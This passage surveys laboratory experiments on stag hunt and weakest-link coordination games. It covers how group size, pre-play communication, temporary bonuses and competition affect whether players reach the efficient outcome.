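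To test whether risk aversion affected the results, Dal Bó and colleagues had another 70 students play the same 16 games for lottery tickets, with each point adding one percentage point to the chance of a $35 prize. These students' choices differed significantly from the original subjects' in three of the 16 games in round 1 and in none by round 15. The pooled data also showed no consistent effect of lottery payments, which three of the experiments used. Ordinary risk aversion is therefore unlikely to explain why so many subjects avoided stag.

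Subtracting the same amount from every payoff changes neither the basin nor the premium, but it may still affect choices somewhat if it turns earnings into losses. Devetag and Ortmann cite two experiments from 2005 that suggest people avoid an action that is certain to lose money, though the effect appears weak in stag hunts.

### One game or many

Dal Bó and colleagues gave two of the 16 games to new groups of students, each of which played a single game for 15 rounds. In both games, these students chose stag significantly more often than students who had played all 16 at once. The difference was more striking in the game with a basin of 0.38. Stag had fallen to 20 percent by round 15 among students who played all 16 games, but among those who played only this one, it became more common with experience and reached high levels, even though hare was risk-dominant. The table therefore probably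 understates how often people choose stag when they face a single game, especially when the basin is medium-sized.

One of two possible reasons the researchers considered was that 16 games are harder to think about than one. They tested this with single games that had five actions and five equilibria, and students chose stag about as often as in the simple versions. The number of actions is therefore an unlikely cause, but the effort of making 16 decisions at a time could still be one.

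The other possibility was that students carried over expectations from one game to the next. In round 1 they chose stag more often in a game when the games next to it on the screen had larger basins. By the last round this effect was no longer statistically significant.

Playing many games does not always reduce stag choices. In an experiment that Frederick Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio published in 2000, subjects played 75 stag hunts in a row, and the value of the hare changed at random every round. The experimenters also scrambled the action labels, so a subject could not simply repeat the last choice. Devetag and Ortmann give the results:

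| Value of hare, as a share of the payoff when both choose stag | Stag, first ten rounds | Stag, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Below one half (stag is risk-dominant) | 85% | almost 100% |
| Above one half (hare is risk-dominant) | 65% | about 90% |

David Cooper and van Huyck (2017) replicated the main result, finding that play converges to stag when a convention emerges across similar games.

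These subjects stayed in groups of eight, so they had more reason to build trust than Dal Bó's students, who never met the same partner twice. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the cohorts of 2001 also had eight members and played 75 rounds, yet at most 44 percent of them chose stag at the end. Devetag and Ortmann suggest that changing the game each round makes it harder to learn from any one result and leads people to look for a general principle. "Choose the action that is best for both" is easy to find. Also, in about half the rounds hare paid less than half as much as stag, which makes stag the better choice under both theories, and trust built in those rounds may have carried over to the rest.

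### Differences between people

Subjects who get feedback soon react to the people they meet, which makes it hard to tell how willing they were to choose stag initially. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) avoided this by having 606 students at Purdue University play seven stag hunts with new partners and no feedback. Each player earned 70 if both chose stag, and a player who chose it alone earned 10. Hare paid between 20 and 60, which gave basins from 0.83 down to 0.17. The researchers scored each student by how often they chose stag, giving more weight to games with a larger basin.

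The score predicted what students later did in a game about teamwork. In each match, two students played three rounds together, each time choosing between a team task (stag) and an individual task (hare). The team task initially paid 87 to each student if both chose it and 17 to a student who chose it alone, while the individual task paid 73, giving stag a basin of attraction of 0.2. Before each choice, either student could pay 15 to raise the team payoff for the rest of the match. The increase varied from 2 to 20 between matches.

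A student whose score was one standard deviation higher was about four percentage points more likely to choose the team task, and also about four points more likely to invest in the rounds where an equilibrium with steady teamwork calls for it. Pairs whose average score was one standard deviation higher were about seven points more likely to make every choice efficiently; the overall rate was 43 percent. Students who were better at recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes also did somewhat better, while a test of abstract reasoning predicted little. The willingness to choose stag thus seems to depend partly, but only modestly, on a stable trait.

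Overall, the students chose the team task 86 percent of the time, far more often than most subjects choose stag in games with a basin of 0.2. Investment enlarged the basin, but at the smallest increase six investments raised it only to 0.32, and the rate of teamwork varied only modestly with the size of the increase. Having the same partner for three rounds probably helped. Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton found in 2001 that 60 percent of subjects chose stag in the first round when they knew they would keep their partner, compared with 30 percent when partners changed. The name "team task" may also have encouraged some students to choose it.

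Seeing a partner invest also raised a student's chance of choosing the team task in the same round by about ten percentage points. This effect was about the same however much each investment added to the team payoff. It should have grown with that amount if students had been reacting only to the larger basin, which suggests that they took the investment as a sign of what their partner was about to do.

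## Can talk, bonuses or competition bring groups to the efficient outcome?

Players could also signal their intentions with a message instead of a costly investment. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they are free to send and not binding. Players can ignore them, so talk removes none of the game's equilibria, but it may still change which one people reach.

### One speaker or two

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested talk in a stag hunt with the worked example's payoffs multiplied by 100, so two stag players earned 1,000 points each and a hare player always earned 800. Subjects played 22 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions they could not send messages. In others, one player in each pair announced an action before the two chose, or both announced at once before choosing. Announcements could only name an action and were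 not binding.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reports that in the last 11 rounds no pairs reached the efficient outcome without messages, while 53 percent did with one-way talk and 90 percent with two-way talk. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, attributes the difference to reassurance, because two-way talk lets both players hear from their partner before they choose. With one-way talk, the speaker gets no message back, and stag is the better choice only if the speaker is more than 80 percent sure that the partner will choose it too. In the first 11 rounds, listeners who heard "stag" chose it 82 percent of the time, so a speaker who announced stag and then chose it earned about 820 points on average, barely more than the certain 800 from hare.

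The ranking of one-way and two-way talk changed when Cooper and colleagues added a cooperative action like the one in their 1990 experiments. One-way talk then made the efficient equilibrium more common, while two-way talk did not always reduce coordination failure. A likely reason is that two people who speak at once can name different actions, or can both promise to cooperate even though neither has any reason to follow through. One-way talk also worked best in their battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. Pairs matched 95 percent of the time with one speaker, 55 percent with two and less than half the time with none.

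### Aumann's objection

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk should be useless in some stag hunts. In his example, both players earn 9 if they choose stag and 7 if they choose hare. If they choose differently, the hare player earns 8 and the stag player earns nothing.

A player earns more if her partner chooses stag, whatever she plans to choose herself. Her pay rises from 0 to 9 if she chooses stag and from 7 to 8 if she chooses hare. She therefore announces stag in either case, and her partner learns nothing from the message. A partner who would have chosen hare without the message should still choose hare. In the 1992 game, by contrast, a hare player earned 800 whatever her partner chose, so she had nothing to gain by lying. Aumann's argument helped persuade Harsanyi to stop using payoff dominance.

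The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin found the argument strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, explain the two properties that Farrell and Rabin look for in a credible message. A message is self-committing if a sender who expects the partner to believe it wants to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the sender wants the partner to believe it only when it is true. In Aumann's game, "I will choose stag" is self-committing but not self-signaling.

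Farrell also thought it could matter whether a player chooses before or after sending a message. A player who has already chosen hare can use a message only to mislead, but one who speaks first can still decide to keep her word, and she gains by doing so if her partner believes her.

### Two tests with different answers

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997, published 2001) varied the incentive to lie in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* Students in Manchester played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the sessions with talk, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose ...". The table gives the payoffs of the three games and how often pairs kept an agreement to choose stag.

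| | Hare pays the same either way | Hare pays more if the partner chooses stag | Hare pays more if the partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose stag | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| You alone choose stag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| You alone choose hare | 800 | 900 | 700 |
| Both choose hare | 800 | 700 | 900 |
| Times both players announced stag | 148 | 130 | 25 |
| Times both then chose it | 137 | 32 | 18 |

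Talk raised the share of pairs at the efficient outcome from 2 to 70 percent in the game where hare paid the same whatever the partner chose. It raised the share only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent in a second game, where a hare player earned more if the partner chose stag and so had an incentive to lie. Players announced stag about equally often in both games, so the difference came from how often they kept their word. In the second game, talk also raised the share of mismatched pairs from 27 to 47 percent. Average earnings in that game work out at about 640 points a round with talk and 650 without, while two hare players would have earned 700 each.

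The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the incentive to lie, because the change in payoffs also made stag riskier. To justify choosing stag, a player had to be 87.5 percent sure that the partner would choose it too in the game with the incentive to lie, compared with 80 percent in the other game. But when both players had announced stag in the game with the incentive to lie, each chose it only about half the time, far too seldom to justify stag under either set of payoffs.

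In the third game a hare player wanted the partner to choose hare too, so nobody had a reason to lie. Even so, only about half the announcements in the single session with talk were for stag, and most pairs settled on hare. Clark and colleagues suggest that 1,000 points was too little above 900 to tempt people to try for stag.

Charness found the opposite in Barcelona with payoffs like Aumann's. One player in each pair wrote a message by hand, and players changed partners within groups of six for ten rounds. When the sender wrote the message before choosing, 86 percent of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 16 percent without messages. Messages worked about equally well in all three versions of the game, although the efficient choice was worthwhile only if a player was at least two thirds sure that the partner would make it too in one version, and seven eighths sure in another.

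When senders had to choose their action before writing, the share fell to 38 percent. Of the six groups that played this way, two chose stag almost throughout, two soon switched almost entirely to hare, and two stayed mixed. In a cautious test that counts each group as one observation, the share differed significantly from that in the sessions where the message came first, but not from that in the sessions without messages. The order of decisions mattered, as Farrell had expected, although six groups is a small sample.

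In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more, 79 percent of the Barcelona senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did. The students therefore did not simply feel bound by what they had written.

Payoffs alone can't explain why talk worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. Charness also ran the Manchester game that gave players a reason to lie, and 84 percent of pairs reached the efficient outcome with one-way talk. That leaves the number of speakers, the handwritten messages and the different students as possible reasons.

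In a later experiment, *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) had people in the United States play 15 rounds online with changing partners. In the last five rounds, 20 percent of pairs reached the efficient outcome without talk, 90 percent with one-way talk and 51 percent with two-way talk. When only one player spoke, that player proposed stag 92 percent of the time. When both spoke, both proposed stag in only 62 percent of pairs, and players tended to choose stag only if both had proposed it. A second speaker thus gave each pair another chance to disagree. This result reverses the 1992 ranking, but with about 20 people in each treatment, it does not settle which form of talk is better.

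### When talk has more to overcome

Agranov also ran a version in which the stag outcome paid the pair the same total, but only one player earned more there than at hare. Only 2 percent of pairs reached stag without talk, compared with 27 percent with one-way talk and 28 percent with two-way talk. Players followed the speaker's message at least 80 percent of the time, so distrust was not the main problem. Speakers proposed stag much less often, 38 percent of the time when they stood to gain from it and 48 percent when they did not.

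Subjects in all these earlier experiments knew the payoffs. In a Dutch study, *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (Hallers-Haalboom, de Jaegher and colleagues, 2025), 127 pairs of students had to work out the payoffs over 40 rounds. Pairs reached the stag outcome more often as they played, but only if they could communicate. Keeping the same partner for 40 rounds was not enough, though it was for the fixed pairs of 1990, who could read their payoffs from a table. Talking may have both helped the Dutch pairs discover that stag paid more and reassured them about each other.

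Seeing a partner's past choices can also reassure players. Duffy and Feltovich used a stag hunt in which hare paid the same whatever the partner chose, so a player planning to choose hare gained nothing by lying about it. In this game, one-way talk raised the share of stag choices from 61 to 84 percent. Showing one player what the partner had done in the previous round, with someone else, had a somewhat smaller effect, raising the share to 76 percent.

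### Messages in groups of nine

A weakest-link group needs every member to keep their word. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play eight rounds with the 1990 payoffs. In the sessions with talk, each player sent a number from 1 to 7 before choosing, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. After the round, players learned only the group's minimum and their own pay.

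By the end, most members chose effort 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four groups without. Counting a majority as success is generous in a weakest-link game, where the lowest choice limits everyone's payoff, but average earnings were also higher with messages, at about $7.60 a person compared with $4.40 without. Members of a group of nine would have earned $5.60 each if all had always chosen 1, and $10.40 if all had always chosen 7. One group with messages achieved that maximum, while two earned less than $5.60 a person.

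About 80 percent of people chose 7 in the first round whether or not they could send messages. Of those who announced 7 in that round, 86 percent chose it. But if all nine members of a group announce 7 and each keeps their word with that probability, the chance that a member's eight partners all choose 7 is only about 30 percent, well below the one half needed to justify choosing 7 over 1. Talk mainly helped in later rounds, when it usually stopped effort from collapsing.

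Blume and Ortmann also tested the 1991 median game, in which a single broken promise does little harm. In seven of the eight groups with messages, most players ended up choosing 7, compared with two of the eight groups without. Messages did affect first-round choices in this game, with 54 percent of players choosing 7, compared with 29 percent without messages.

### Raising the reward for a while

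A manager who wants to lift a failing group could also pay more for success. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, a study published in 2006, tested this in Barcelona and Cleveland with fixed groups of four. The "employees" of a "firm" each chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

payoff = 200 − 5 × (own effort) + B × (lowest effort in the group).

The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds. At that rate, a player could expect to gain from raising effort by one step only if they were about 94 percent sure that each of the three others would choose at least that higher level, assuming the others chose independently. By round 10, the lowest effort was zero in 45 of 58 groups.

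The experimenters then raised the rate to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 of the groups, and in 33 of them the minimum was higher in round 20 than in round 10. Of the 38 groups that had been stuck at zero, 15 had all four members at 40 by round 20, while 11 were still at zero. Groups whose rate stayed at 6 took the same break between blocks and did not improve, so a fresh start alone was not enough.

A larger raise did not work better. At a rate of 14, a player needed to be only about 71 percent sure that each of the others would raise their effort for it to be worthwhile to do the same, compared with 85 percent at a rate of 8. But among the groups that had been stuck at zero, seven of 24 reached full effort at the rate of 14, compared with eight of 14 groups at the two lower rates combined. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal to everyone to try again at the same time.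 Groups did better when more members responded with a large increase in effort.

After ten rounds at 14, the experimenters lowered the bonus rate in some groups. When they cut it to 10, the average minimum rose. When they returned it to 6, the average minimum fell sharply but stayed above its starting level. Eight of the ten groups that returned to 6 had raised their minimum above zero before the cut, and four of those eight kept or regained that earlier minimum.

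A temporary bonus can therefore have a lasting effect, but the evidence on what happens when pay returns fully to its old level comes from only a handful of groups. The large groups in the 1990 study kept none of their gains once effort became costly again. The groups of four were much smaller, and their members saw everyone's effort after each round. In a related experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that groups were much less likely to recover after a raise if they were told only the group's minimum effort.

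### Competition and slow growth

Gary Bornstein, Uri Gneezy and Rosemarie Nagel (2002) set groups of seven against each other in the weakest-link game. The group with the higher minimum earned the usual payoffs and the other group earned nothing. If they tied, everyone received half the usual payoffs. If one member of a tied group dropped below its minimum, the whole group would earn nothing. But no member could raise the group's minimum alone, so tied groups could still be in equilibrium at any effort level.

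Competing groups moved toward higher effort than groups that played separately. Telling separate groups about each other's minimum also helped a little, even without a prize. But higher effort did not mean higher pay. On the 1990 scale, players in two competing groups could earn at most $0.65 each on average, whether one group won at effort 7 or both tied there. Two separate groups stuck at effort 1 would earn $0.70 a person. This kind of competition could benefit an employer who profits from effort, but the players would benefit only if the prize came on top of their usual pay.

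Roberto Weber (2006) instead tried to avoid failure from the start. He began with pairs, which usually reach high effort, and gradually added people until the groups had 12 members. Some of these groups kept up high effort, although groups that start out that large almost always fail. According to Devetag and Ortmann, success can carry over to larger groups if trust builds slowly and newcomers know the group's history.

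Adding one newcomer to an established group can work because members need less confidence in the newcomer than they would need in each member of a new group. At the 1990 payoffs, a member of a new group of 12 must be about 94 percent sure that each of the 11 others will choose effort 7 before choosing it too. If ten of the others have already chosen 7 for many rounds, and the member is 99 percent sure that each will do so again, the member needs to be only about 55 percent sure of the newcomer.

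### How common is coordination failure?

Colin Camerer's 2003 book *Behavioral Game Theory* lists "Coordination failure is common" among the basic conclusions of this research. The early experiments support this conclusion. Large groups in weakest-link games fell to the lowest effort, groups in median games stayed where they began, and pairs with changing partners settled on hare. Devetag and Ortmann accept these results as solid. Other researchers found the same fall in effort using the same payoffs in groups of 6 to 14, and using similar payoffs with slightly different numbers of effort levels.

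One objection to the early experiments is that they combined many conditions that make coordination failure likely. The 1990 groups were large, played few rounds, had only seven effort levels to choose from and could not talk. In the 1992 stag hunt, players had a new partner each time. Changing one of these conditions often improved the result. For example, players who could choose among 101 effort levels tended to raise their effort gradually, probably because a small increase risked little money.

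Charging people to play also helped. In 1993, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned places in a median game, and the groups moved to the efficient equilibrium. Someone who pays $1.20 for a place presumably expects to earn at least that much, and everyone can see what the others paid.

Devetag and Ortmann argue that most of these changes make the laboratory more like ordinary life, where people talk, watch each other and meet again. They conclude that coordination failure is probably "the exception rather than the rule", both in experiments and outside them. They concede that a review of experiments can hardly settle the question, because researchers have rarely matched their payoffs and group sizes to real cases.

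A list of successful remedies is also weak evidence about how often groups fail, since experimenters choose remedies they expect to work. Even so, 11 of the 38 groups stuck at zero stayed there after experimenters raised the bonus, and pairs in Manchester broke three quarters of their agreements when they had a reason to lie. The two sides disagree more about which experiments resemble the outside world than about what happened in them. A small firm whose staff talk every day has much in common with the successful treatments, while strangers deciding whether to enter a new market may be closer to the groups of 1990.
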